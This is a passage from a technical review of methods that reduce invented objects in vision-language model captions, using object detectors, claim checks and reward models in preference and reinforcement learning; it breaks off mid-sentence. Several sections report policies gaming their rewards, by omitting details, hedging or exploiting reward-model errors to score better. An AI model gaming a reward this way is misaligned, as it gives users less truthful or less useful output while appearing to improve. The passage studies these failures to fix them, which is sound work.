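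Harder tests, such as *HalDec-Bench* and Madinei and colleagues' pictures without people, still find plenty of errors in recent models. To measure what claim checking adds to a current model, developers would need to use tests like these to compare it with a version trained without the claim checks.

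## Object detectors and specialist vision tools as checkers

When a vision-language model checks claims, it can share the policy model's biases, such as a tendency to predict the word "clock" when describing a kitchen. An object detector, which locates objects in an image, doesn't process the description or predict words, so it lacks this bias. Training on detector results has reduced invented objects about as much as RLAIF-V has, and the checks require much less compute. But detectors can check only a few kinds of claim, and they often miss small objects.

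### How a detector checks a claim

Older detectors recognize a fixed list of categories, such as the 80 in COCO. An open-vocabulary detector accepts any noun or short phrase as a query and returns boxes around the matching regions, each with a score for how well the region fits the words. To check "There is a clock on the wall", a program extracts the noun "clock", sends it to the detector and compares the best score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.35, the program accepts the clock if the best score is 0.41 and rejects it if the best score is 0.12.

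The boxes also allow some checks of number and position, but little else.

| Claim | Can a detector check it? |
|---|---|
| There is a dog. | Yes |
| There are three dogs. | Yes, by counting boxes, unless the dogs overlap |
| The dog is to the left of the bench. | Yes, by comparing the two boxes |
| The dog is under the bench. | Partly, because "under" and "in front of" can look alike in a flat image |
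| The dog is chasing a ball. | Only that there is a dog and a ball |
| The bench is made of wood. | Only that there is a bench |
| The scene is peaceful. | No |

The threshold on detector scores is a weak point. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores are made for ranking boxes and are not calibrated probabilities that an object is present. Rewording the query can change the score, and a background texture can produce a high one.

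Detectors tend to give small and half-hidden objects low scores. If a real cup on a distant shelf scores 0.22, the program rejects a true claim. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would let the program accept the cup, but it might also let a round plate pass as a clock. In training, a false rejection ranks an answer that mentions the cup below one that doesn't, so the policy learns to leave out small objects.

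Extracting nouns also discards negation, so a simple program counts "The street has no cars" as an error when the detector finds no cars. RLAIF-V's yes/no questions at least keep the negation.

### SENTINEL

The most detailed test of detectors as a source of preference pairs comes from Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. They found that invented objects become more common as a description goes on, and that removing them from the second sentence makes them rarer in the sentences that follow. Their method, SENTINEL, therefore compares single sentences instead of whole answers:

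1. The policy writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description.
2. A parser extracts the concrete objects from each candidate. From "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table", it keeps the cat, the chair and the table. The cat's size and color, the sitting and the position go unchecked.
3. Two open-vocabulary detectors, GroundingDINO and YOLO World, look for each object. The object counts as factual if both find it, as hallucinated if neither does, and as uncertain if they disagree.
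4. A sentence with a hallucinated object becomes the rejected half of a pair. The preferred half is a sentence with only factual objects, at least one of which the description has already mentioned.
5. The program adds the preferred sentence to the description and starts again from step 1.

Each pair therefore consists of two possible continuations of the same error-free text. Peng and colleagues train on these pairs with a version of DPO that includes the preceding sentences, the context $c$, in the input:

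$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x,c,y_w) - \rho(x,c,y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho(x,c,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x,c)$, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ are single sentences. Leaving the shared context out of the compared text saves computation without changing the result, because its terms would cancel. The important difference from RLAIF-V is that a SENTINEL pair lowers the probability of one sentence, while an RLAIF-V pair can lower the probability of a whole answer because of one false claim.

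Training on single sentences gave a hallucination rate of 4.3% on Object HalBench, compared with 10.1% for ordinary DPO on whole captions, using 8,600 pairs in both cases. However, the whole captions had errors either in every sentence or in almost none, so the test doesn't show how SENTINEL would compare with RLAIF-V's more closely matched answers.

The data came from about 4,000 images, whose human labels were not used. The table shows results for LLaVA 1.5 7B after one pass through the pairs, along with Peng and colleagues' figures for RLAIF-V on the same model.

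| Measure | Before | SENTINEL | RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower is better* | | | |
| Object HalBench, responses | 52.7% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | 35.5% | 14.6% | 15.7% |
| *Higher is better* | | | |
| HallusionBench | 46.9 | 47.6 | 35.4 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.2 | 55.1 |
| MM-Vet | 31.0 | 32.6 | 29.9 |

The gaps between the two methods on the first two measures could be due to chance, but the 12-point gap on HallusionBench is too large for that. That gap may reflect the amount of training more than the checker, since SENTINEL updates a small set of added parameters in one pass, while RLAIF-V runs four rounds of four passes each.

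On AMBER's yes/no questions, F1 rose by 6.3 points for object existence and 4.9 for number, but only 2.9 for relations and 1.0 for actions. This is roughly the order one would expect from training on detector verdicts, although SENTINEL's detectors check only whether objects are present, not how many there are.

Peng and colleagues don't report AMBER's coverage score, so part of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer things. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's descriptions as slightly more detailed than the original model's (8.32 against 8.21 out of 10), which is some evidence against this. But it rated only the text, and sentences about atmosphere can also seem detailed. In one printed example, the original model describes a bathroom with a bathtub, a shower, bottles, a toothbrush and a cup. The trained model mentions two sinks and a mirror, then the color scheme and a "sense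 of depth and spaciousness". It leaves out the shower, which GPT-4V's description also mentions.

SENTINEL also worked on newer models when Peng and colleagues sampled new sentences from each one. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 14.3% to 4.8% for Qwen2-VL 7B and from 15.0% to 4.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with almost no change in general ability. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on its own claim checks, the rate fell only from 15.1% to 11.5%. The gap between the two final rates is larger than chance would explain. An independent checker may therefore help most with models that have few obvious errors left, though the two experiments also used different training data and compared text of different lengths.

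### Why two detectors worked better than one

Peng and colleagues repeated the training with different detectors. When they used only one, they treated every object it failed to find as hallucinated.

| Detector | Object HalBench, responses |
|---|---|
| OmDet | 19.3% |
| GroundingDINO | 14.3% |
| YOLO World | 12.3% |
| GroundingDINO and YOLO World | 6.6% |

The two detectors together did better than either alone, by more than chance would explain. Peng and colleagues don't explain why the pair's figure is 6.6% in this comparison when their main result is 4.3%. They blame OmDet's poor result on how often it detects objects that aren't there (false positives).

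A made-up example shows how a second detector helps. Suppose each detector misses 20% of the small objects that are present and wrongly finds 10% of those that are absent, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 100 mentions of present objects and 100 mentions of absent ones.

| | Both find it | They disagree | Neither finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real small objects | 64 | 32 | 4 |
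| 100 invented objects | 1 | 18 | 81 |

A single detector would reject 20 of the real objects, while the pair would reject only four, but the program can't use 32 of the mentions of real objects or 18 of the mentions of invented ones. In practice the benefit is smaller, because tiny or badly lit objects are hard for both detectors.

Discarding the disagreements seems to matter a lot. SENTINEL reached 4.3% when it ignored uncertain objects, 8.3% when it treated them as hallucinated and 10.3% when it treated them as factual. Akhter and colleagues similarly found that, for text, wrong verdicts do more damage than abstentions. RLAIF-V could treat claims as uncertain and leave them out when "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable.

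The rest of the procedure mattered as much as the detectors. When Peng and colleagues built the context from the model's usual sentences instead of error-free ones, the hallucination rate rose from 4.3% to 8.6%, and with hallucinated sentences it rose to 14.3%. The number of pairs had a larger effect. With only 2,000 pairs, the rate was 39.0%, compared with 12.2% for RLHF-V, which used 1,400 human corrections. A detector-labeled pair is therefore less effective than a human-corrected one, but detector labels are cheap enough for developers to collect many more of them.

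### Other automatic scores for preference pairs

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) turns the CHAIR benchmark score into a training signal. The model being trained writes two answers, and a detector called DETR lists the COCO objects in the image. A program matches the objects in each answer to this list, using synonyms, and prefers the answer with the smaller share of unlisted objects. Ties made up almost 90% of the data, and discarding them left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA 1.5 7B.

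This check is narrower than SENTINEL's because DETR recognizes only COCO's 80 categories. It can penalize an answer for inventing a chair but not a lamp, which isn't one of those categories. The score is also a proportion, which worked less well than a count in RLAIF-V, but Compagnoni and colleagues don't compare the two.

The results depend on how closely DPO keeps the policy to its starting point, which $\beta$ controls.

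| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Object HalBench, responses | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 47.4% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 20.1% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 13.1% | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 8.6% | 14.7% | 46.6% |

Coverage falls along with hallucination. At $\beta = 0.2$, the model mentions about a tenth fewer of the annotated objects than before training. The detector's false rejections could cause this loss, but a general shift toward caution could too. Training and testing also use almost the same measure. Both count COCO objects, so the Object HalBench results provide little evidence about invented objects outside the 80 COCO categories. On AMBER, which has its own annotations, the hallucination rate still fell by more than half.

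LLaVA 1.5 7B kept its general ability, but LLaVA-MORE 8B, a related model with a newer language model, lost some. At $\beta = 0.2$, LLaVA-MORE's score fell from 39.4 to 36.8 on MMMU and from 61.8 to 59.0 on AI2D, a test of reading diagrams.

*CLIP-DPO* (2024) ranks the policy's own captions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, and forms preference pairs from the ranking. It doesn't use claims or detectors. A similarity score can in principle respond to anything in a caption, including colors and actions, but it doesn't show which statement is wrong. In Peng and colleagues' comparison on LLaVA 1.5 7B, *CLIP-DPO* scored 16.6% on AMBER, compared with 14.6% for SENTINEL and 15.7% for RLAIF-V. With about 1,000 images, these results are too close to rank.

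As Peng and colleagues describe it, HSA-DPO (2024) uses GPT-4V's labels to train its own checker, a smaller model that detects hallucinations, and then rewrites the faulty passages to produce 6,000 preference pairs. Its loss also weights errors by severity, whereas RLAIF-V counts them. On LLaVA 1.5 13B, HSA-DPO lowered the Object HalBench rate from 46.0% to 5.3%. Ordinary DPO on the same data reached 6.7%, so the severity weighting made no clear difference. SENTINEL reached 3.3%, but its difference from HSA-DPO could also be due to chance. HSA-DPO's detector can cover more than objects, but it inherits GPT-4V's mistakes, and the method depends on a stronger proprietary model, which RLAIF-V is designed to avoid.

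### Tools that correct finished answers

Some of the earliest tool-based checkers leave the model that wrote the answer unchanged. Woodpecker (2023) extracts the main objects from an answer and writes questions about them. A detector checks which objects are present and counts them, a visual question-answering model answers questions about their attributes, and GPT-3.5 rewrites the answer to fit the findings. UNIHD (2024) adds a tool for reading text in images and a web search for facts, then has GPT-4V or Gemini use the results to judge each claim, without rewriting it. Its benchmark, MHaluBench, has labeled claims from image captioning, visual question answering and text-to-image generation.

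Woodpecker's gains are modest by later standards. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, Peng and colleagues report that it lowered the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object from 52.7% to 39.6%, but lowered the share of hallucinated mentions only from 27.9% to 26.4%. Compagnoni and colleagues report a fall from 35.0% to 30.4% on AMBER and a 2.8-point loss in coverage.

Peng and colleagues also tested their check without training the model. The model wrote five candidates for each sentence, and GroundingDINO filtered out those that mentioned objects it didn't detect. This lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only to 33.5%, far above the trained model's 4.3%. The gap is partly because the filter used one detector and could choose among only five sentences. But training, unlike filtering, can also make the model less likely to name objects it can't see clearly, including in images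 that no detector has checked.

Ren and colleagues try to make a single detector more reliable by asking it the same thing four times, as "clock", "a photo of clock", "an image containing clock" and "clock in the scene". If the clock is real, all four queries should score well and point to the same place. The average of the four best scores gives the semantic support $S_{\text{sem}}$. The spatial support is a product of three numbers:

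$$S_{\text{spa}} = \rho \, u \, \bar d, \qquad S = \sqrt{S_{\text{sem}} \, S_{\text{spa}}}$$

In this formula, $\rho$ is the share of queries whose best boxes form the largest overlapping group, $u$ is the average overlap within that group, and $\bar d$ measures how clearly each best box beats the runner-up. Suppose $S_{\text{sem}}$ is 0.45 for two objects. For the first, three of the four boxes overlap by 80% on average and $\bar d$ is 0.7, so $S_{\text{spa}} = 0.75 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ and $S \approx 0.43$. For the second, the four boxes are in different places, so $\rho$ is 0.25 and the method sets $u$ to 0.25. With $\bar d = 0.6$, the final score is 0.13.

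The program deletes low-scoring objects from captions. For LLaVA 1.5 7B, this lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 49.4% to 32.8%. As a control, Ren and colleagues deleted the same number of objects at random, which lowered the share to 43.4%. Random deletion alone would therefore account for more than a third of the improvement. The spatial part added little, since averaging the four scores without it gave 33.0%.

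Their figures also show that the method deletes real objects. The detector checked 1,569 object mentions, of which 373 were hallucinated and 38 were too ambiguous to classify. The program rejected 464. Even if those included every hallucinated and ambiguous mention, the other 53 referred to objects that were in the picture. The number must be higher, because a third of the captions still contained an invented object. On yes/no questions about objects, the method raised accuracy from 79.9% to 83.1% when the absent objects were ones that often occur with those in the image, but lowered it from 90.3% to 88.5% when they were random. Ren and colleagues attribute this loss to the method overcorrecting real objects that have weak support. They also note that the spatial check can go wrong when an image contains several objects of the same kind, since each query may pick a different one.

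Detectors can also find what a caption leaves out, which RLAIF-V's score never rewards. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to suggest objects likely to appear with those in a caption, and three detectors look for them. The program adds an object if the detectors' combined confidence is at least 0.5, and deletes one only if none of the three finds it. This deletion rule protects small objects but lets more invented ones through. A vision-language model then describes a close-up of each added object, and GPT-4o rewrites the caption.

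Lee and colleagues tested this on 266 crowded 4K photographs, each with at least ten small objects. Llama 3.2 rated the revised captions higher than the originals, from 0.68 to 0.73 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.83 to 0.84 for Qwen2-VL. The hallucination test is less convincing, because when GPT-4o used only the captions to answer questions about which objects were in each image, its accuracy stayed between 48% and 52% before and after revision, about the same as guessing. Recall was below 17% throughout, so the captions still left out most of the objects in the questions. Revision also added an error to one sample caption, which originally described a blue race car and then named the wrong model of Fiat. A detector can't catch that error because it can confirm only that a car is present.

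### Training a verifier with help from detectors

*VL-GENRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses detector verdicts to train a vision-language verifier instead of using them directly. A weak model writes answers that are meant to be wrong, but some are right and would teach the verifier to reject correct answers. Two detection programs, GroundingDINO and Detectron2, therefore look for the objects in each answer. If an object is missing from the image, the answer stays in the data as a bad example. Otherwise, a stronger model decides whether the answer is roughly correct. If it is, a good answer in which a language model has swapped some of the objects takes its place. The prompt for extracting objects excludes anything an answer mentions only as a possibility, which avoids one problem with hedged claims.

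Zhang and colleagues tested the verifier on VLRewardBench, where it has to pick the better of two answers. On the 749 pairs that concern hallucination, the detector step raised a Qwen-based verifier's accuracy from 70.1% to 78.2%. An InternVL-based verifier's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 76.6%, so the benefit may depend on the model. Training on written critiques and further rounds brought the Qwen verifier to 82.4%, ahead of GPT-4o (67.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (72.5%). The Qwen verifier did worse than both on reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to their reliance on object detection.

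The gains were much smaller when the verifier had to choose the best of 16 sampled answers on LLaVA Bench.

| Model writing the answers | Ordinary reward model | VL-GenRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| InternVL2.5 4B | −2.7 | +0.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | −4.7 | +1.5 |
| Average | −1.8 | +0.9 |

The figures are changes from the score without selection. VL-GenRM raised all three models' scores slightly, while an ordinary reward model lowered two of them but did better on Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA Bench measures helpfulness as well as truthfulness, so a verifier that is good at spotting invented objects may not raise scores much there.

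### Detectors or vision-language labelers

None of these papers varies the checker while keeping everything else the same. A fair test would give the same sampled answers to two detectors and to a labeler such as LLaVA-NeXT 34B, train the same policy on each set of verdicts, and measure coverage as well as hallucination. In the comparisons with RLAIF-V, the answers, the unit of comparison and the amount of training all differ. These comparisons show that detectors are accurate enough to remove most invented objects, but they do not show that detectors identify them more accurately than labeler models do.

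Vision-language models and detectors probably make different kinds of error. Vision-language models tend to accept plausible objects that are absent, such as the look-alikes in PVFH-Bench, while detectors are more likely to reject real objects that are small or partly hidden. Detectors can also be misled by plausible objects. Ren and colleagues' spatial score ranked a present object above an absent one only 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%) on questions about absent objects that often occur with those in the image.

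Detectors take much less computing time. Ren and colleagues ran 6,276 queries and edited the captions in just over three minutes on one consumer graphics card, or about 0.03 seconds per query. At that speed, the estimated 1.28 million checks in RLAIF-V would take less than 11 hours on one card. Collecting the data for RLAIF-V 7B took 384 processor-hours, though part of that probably went into writing the answers, which a detector doesn't speed up.

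Some tools are more independent of the policy than others. LLaVA 1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder, so if the encoder doesn't clearly distinguish a magazine from a newspaper, the ranking in *CLIP-DPO* is likely to miss the difference too. GroundingDINO and YOLO World are separate models, and they don't receive the sentence that made the magazine seem plausible. However, they can't check claims about actions, materials and most relations. Woodpecker and UNIHD address this by sending different claims to different tools. Preference pairs could be checked the same way, with detectors checking which objects are present and a labeler checking the rest.

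## Claim checks as rewards in online reinforcement learning

RLAIF-V collects preference pairs four times and makes several passes through each batch. In online reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers at every training step, and a program scores each one before the next update. In several experiments, claim-based rewards made captions both more truthful and more detailed, but only when the reward also accounted for what a caption left out. Most of these experiments depend on reference captions or a proprietary judge, so they are weak evidence for open models that check claims against the image alone.

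### From stored pairs to fresh answers

Training on fresh answers avoids distribution shift because they contain the policy's current mistakes. Unlike a preference pair, a numerical reward can also reflect how much better one answer is than another.

Two algorithms are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward. If an answer earns more than predicted, PPO makes it more probable, but it limits how far a single update can move the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward $r_i$ compared with the rest of the group:

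$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. One wrong verdict can therefore have a large effect when the answers in a group have nearly equal rewards, much as it can create a preference pair in RLAIF-V.

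Checking every claim in every new answer takes many calls to a labeler. *FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) avoided this by training reward models in advance. LLaVA 1.5 13B labeled the claims in sampled answers, and three reward models learned from these labels to detect errors about objects, attributes and relations. During PPO, only the reward models had to score new answers. However, a reward model adds its own mistakes to the labeler's, and the policy may learn to exploit them, as happened in Sun and colleagues' early work with human preferences.

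### One score for correctness and one for detail

*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same general approach to detailed captions, using a method called FeedQuill. A language model splits each sampled caption into "primitive information units", the smallest statements that make sense on their own. Several open vision-language models from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL families then judge whether each statement is correct, answering "yes" or "no", and the method combines their answers. Asking whether the statement is correct avoids most of the ambiguity that negative claims cause in RLAIF-V's questions.

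For a caption with $N$ units, the verdicts give two scores:

$$c_p = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N}, \qquad c_r = N$$

The first score favors accurate captions, and the second, which counts false units as well as true ones, favors detailed captions. Ye and colleagues rank the sampled captions by each score separately and train one reward model on each set of pairs. They then use PPO to maximize the sum of the two models' outputs, giving the detail model's output half weight.

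RLAIF-V's count gives the same score to an answer with eight claims and an answer with five if each has one rejected claim. FeedQuill scores the eight-claim answer higher on both the share of correct claims and the number of claims. An answer with ten claims and three rejections has the lowest share of correct claims but the most claims, so its rank depends on how the two scores are weighted.

Ye and colleagues tested each score alone and both together on LLaVA Bench and on their own benchmark, DeCapBench. DeCapBench compares captions of 400 images with very detailed human captions and combines precision with coverage.

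| Reward | LLaVA Bench, 7B | DeCapBench, 7B | LLaVA Bench, 13B | DeCapBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 24.5 | 72.8 | 25.6 |
| Share correct only | 67.3 | 25.2 | 74.3 | 26.2 |
| Number of units only | 46.2 | 10.0 | 56.9 | 15.1 |
| Both | 76.0 | 34.5 | 78.3 | 37.7 |

The policies were LLaVA 1.5 7B and 13B. Rewarding correctness alone brought only small gains, and rewarding the number of units alone made results much worse, but rewarding both worked far better than either. A likely reason is that a policy can raise its share of correct units by saying less, and rewarding the number of units prevents this. However, both benchmarks favor detailed captions, and the ablation doesn't include a hallucination rate for each variant, so it doesn't show whether the reward for detail makes captions less truthful than the reward for correctness alone.

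The full FeedQuill method cut the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's descriptions with an invented object from 47.8% to 5.1%. The share with RLAIF-V was 8.5%, but the difference between the methods could be chance. They also scored almost the same on MMHal-Bench (2.60 for FeedQuill and 2.59 for RLAIF-V), though FeedQuill was 6.3 points ahead on DeCapBench. FeedQuill raised the MMHal-Bench score from 1.85 to 2.60, a relative increase of 40.5%. Ye and colleagues report this as a 40.5% reduction in hallucinations, but it is not a fall in their number.

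A newer starting model, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, improved mainly in the detail of its descriptions. Its DeCapBench score rose from 43.5 to 55.7, just above GPT-4o's 53.4, while its MMHal-Bench score rose only from 2.94 to 3.10.

Using a reward model also makes it matter less whether the stored answers come from other models, because they train only the reward model and the policy still learns from what it writes itself. In RLAIF-V's experiments, pairs that included other models' answers worked much worse than pairs of the policy's own. When Ye and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 13B, reward models based on other models' answers led to a DeCapBench score of 34.8, compared with 26.3 for the policy's own answers and 37.7 for a mixture. On MMHal-Bench, the policy's own answers did better than other models' answers (2.74 against 2.53), and the mixture again did best (2.83).

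Another of their tests supports the idea behind deconfounded sampling. A reward model trained on RLHF-V's human corrections picked the preferred answer in 94.7% of unseen RLHF-V pairs, and one trained on a dataset with deliberately degraded answers reached 99.9% on pairs of that kind. A reward model trained and tested on RLAIF-V pairs reached only 68.1%. Pairs of answers from the same model evidently contain fewer superficial clues to which answer is preferred, although noisy labels would also lower the accuracy.

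### Scoring the differences from a reference caption

The number of units is a crude measure of coverage, because ten trivial statements count as much as ten important ones. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) instead uses a reference caption to find omissions. A judge receives the image, the policy's caption and the reference, and lists the claims on which the two captions differ. For each difference, it decides whether the image supports one caption, both or neither, and records each caption's errors.

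Each error has a severity level: 1 for style, 2 for missing or incomplete details and 3 for false claims. The default weights for these levels are 1, 1.25 and 1.6. If the reference contradicts the image, the error counts against the reference, so the policy doesn't have to copy its mistakes.

Let $D$ be the number of differences, $E_A$ the weighted errors in the policy's caption and $E_B$ those in the reference. The method offers two rewards, one relative to the reference and one based only on the policy's errors, which the paper calls "actor-only":

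$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{1.6\,D}, \qquad R_{\text{actor}} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{1.6\,D}$$

Suppose the judge finds four differences, and that the policy's caption has one false claim and one omission while the reference has one false claim. Then $E_A = 1.6 + 1.25 = 2.85$ and $E_B = 1.6$. The relative reward is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 1.25/6.4 \approx 0.40$, slightly below the 0.5 that a caption as good as the reference would get. The actor-only reward is $1 - 2.85/6.4 \approx 0.55$.

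Both rewards can rise when the policy adds correct details that the reference lacks. In the example, if four such details are counted as four new differences, the actor-only reward rises from 0.55 to 0.78 even though the policy makes the same errors. This encourages coverage, but it can also reward safe, unimportant statements, as the rejected share in RLAIF-V can.

When the judge finds no differences, the formulas don't apply, so the method assigns a fixed neutral reward. It doesn't assign a reward of 1 because that would favor short or noncommittal captions that give the judge little to compare.

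Hedging is another way to avoid errors. The judge's instructions treat "red or orange" as an error if the image clearly shows red, but allow uncertainty when the image is ambiguous. A program also searches the caption for phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "looks like", and multiplies the reward by

$$\exp\big(-0.1 \times \max(0,\; n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\big),$$

where $n_{\text{amb}}$ is the number of such phrases and $n_{\text{free}}$ allows one for every 90 words. A 200-word caption with five hedges has three too many, which lowers an actor-only reward of 0.55 to 0.41. The penalty ignores whether a hedge is justified. The list also includes "around", which could penalize an ordinary phrase such as "a fence around the garden".

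With the relative reward, the penalty roughly halved the rate of hedging, from 1.75 to 0.89 phrases per 100 words. It barely changed the number of hallucinations (1.60 to 1.52 per caption) or missing facts (0.76 to 0.80). Policies therefore learn to hedge under a claim-based reward, but here hedging hid few of the errors that the evaluation counted.

### How whole-caption rewards encourage omission

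For comparison, the *ClaimDiff-RL* experiments also trained models on a single grade from 0 to 10 for the whole caption, with and without a reference. All runs started from Qwen3-VL-32B fine-tuned on detailed captions and used the same judge, 10,000 training images and GRPO settings.

When the reward was a grade for the whole caption, hallucinations fell quickly, but captions left out more facts and became much shorter, especially without a reference. The policy was reducing hallucination partly by saying less. Results on CAPability, a separate captioning benchmark whose F1 scores drop when captions omit things, fit this explanation.

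| Training | Average F1 | F1 for numbers of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Whole-caption grade, with reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Whole-caption grade, no reference | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Claim differences, relative | 71.5 | 49.8 |
| Claim differences, actor-only | 69.3 | 45.6 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to whole-caption grades. For those grades, the judge was instructed to penalize hallucination more than omission, with no limit on how much more. The claim-based reward also penalizes false claims more, but only 28% more with the default weights. A different instruction might have produced longer captions.

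With separate claims, developers can directly adjust the balance between hallucinations and omissions. On 160 images with human captions, a larger penalty for severe errors reduced hallucinations but increased omissions.

| Weights for severity 1, 2 and 3 | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

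These experiments support claim-level rewards, but they don't show that open models can label the claims, because the judge was Google's proprietary Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini also wrote the reference captions and counted the errors in the evaluation, so a blind spot in the model could affect the rewards, the captions and the evaluation results. Three experts checked about 300 of its labels and agreed with 87% of them. In *HalDec-Bench*, the best open model was clearly worse than Gemini 3 Pro at detecting errors, so using an open judge would probably make the reward noisier.

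Gemini also reported fewer errors when it evaluated the same captions without the human reference, with 0.97 hallucinations per caption instead of 1.52 and 0.44 missing facts instead of 0.80. The reference may have helped Gemini find real errors, or it may have led Gemini to reject correct claims that differed from the human caption. The comparison doesn't include the human labels needed to tell which.

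### References from the model being trained

A reference caption need not come from a stronger model. In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B with references that the same model had written before training. A frozen vision-language model compares the new caption with the reference, checks apparent omissions and contradictions against the image, and grades the whole caption from 0 to 10 on correctness, completeness and text quality. The reward is the sum of these grades, weighted by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01 respectively, rather than a count of errors.

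Lu and colleagues argue that even a weak reference can guide the policy beyond its own quality. Suppose an image has $N$ possible facts, of which the reference mentions $m$ at random. A caption has $c$ correct facts and $e$ errors, and the judge catches an error only if it concerns a fact in the reference. The chances that the caption covers the whole reference and that all its errors escape are

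$$P_{\text{cover}} = \prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}, \qquad P_{\text{escape}} = \prod_{j=0}^{e-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}$$

With 50 possible facts and 10 in the reference, a caption's three errors all go undetected about 50% of the time. With 20 in the reference, this happens about 21% of the time. In both cases the best caption covers all 50 facts and has no errors, so a shorter reference weakens the training signal without changing the goal.

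The argument depends on the reference being a random sample, which it isn't. Captions mention prominent things first, and a reference from the same model tends to share the policy's mistakes. Comparing the captions won't reveal an error that both contain, though the judge could still detect it from the image.

Training nevertheless improved truthfulness and coverage. The table also shows what happened when Lu and colleagues removed parts of the reward in the first round. CapMAS and DeCapBench evaluate detailed captions.

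| Reward | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage | DeCapBench precision | DeCapBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 76.3 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 55.6 |
| Full reward, round 1 | 81.5 | 74.0 | 87.8 | 58.8 |
| Without the reference | 76.3 | 70.2 | 85.8 | 53.2 |
| Without the image | 81.4 | 73.8 | 86.9 | 56.5 |
| Without the completeness grade | 81.0 | 72.9 | 87.9 | 55.3 |
| Without the correctness grade | 76.0 | 73.3 | 87.0 | 58.6 |
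| Full reward, round 2 | 86.4 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 60.9 |

Without the completeness grade, precision still improved but recall ended slightly below its starting value. Recall fell further without the reference. Both results are consistent with the evidence from *ClaimDiff-RL* that a reward for avoiding errors doesn't by itself produce fuller captions.

Without the image, a judge that only compared the new caption with one from the untrained model still produced almost all of the gain in CapMAS factuality. Much of the improvement may therefore come from consistency between two captions by the same model, which would make it weaker evidence of how well the judge checks claims visually.

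For the second round, Lu and colleagues started again from the original model and used references from the first trained model. They report that every measure improved over round 1, but DeCapBench precision fell from 87.8 to 86.4.

Another experiment tested whether online training was necessary. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best of eight captions from the untrained model, as scored by the same reward, lowered the average CapMAS score slightly, from 77.9 to 77.7. One round of GRPO raised it from 77.9 to 81.5, so selecting good examples once evidently could not replace repeated updates in this setting.

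In a human evaluation on 500 images, annotators confirmed 8.3 omissions and 1.0 factual errors per caption for the trained model after the second round. GPT-5.4 had 16.0 omissions and 2.0 errors, and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro had 8.6 and 0.9. But the trained model's captions averaged 1,511 words, while GPT-5.4's averaged 372 and Seed's 497. The annotators also excluded mood and interpretation, which take up much of the sample caption that Lu and colleagues print. A user who wants a usable description might prefer the shorter captions despite their omissions.

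The reward matched human rankings on 61.1% of comparisons between two models' captions. Lu and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 50%, but they count ties as agreement, so the true chance level is higher. The reward is therefore a fairly noisy guide to which of two strong captions people prefer.

### Rewards for different parts of a long caption

Peng and colleagues found in their work on SENTINEL that invented objects become more common as a description goes on. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* They split human reference captions into claims and had a judge decide whether a model's caption supports, contradicts or omits each one. They then divided the captions into quarters and labeled each sentence by the claims it matched.

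Across six models and 198 images, contradictions were most common in the middle of a caption. The share of sentences that matched no reference claim rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last, after weighting for the type of claim. In three models, contradictions were less common in the last quarter than in the first. Models often seem to end with vague remarks about atmosphere instead of specific errors, although an unmatched sentence can also contain a correct detail that the reference omits.

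The reward that Hu and colleagues built from this analysis, called PAGER, starts with coverage:

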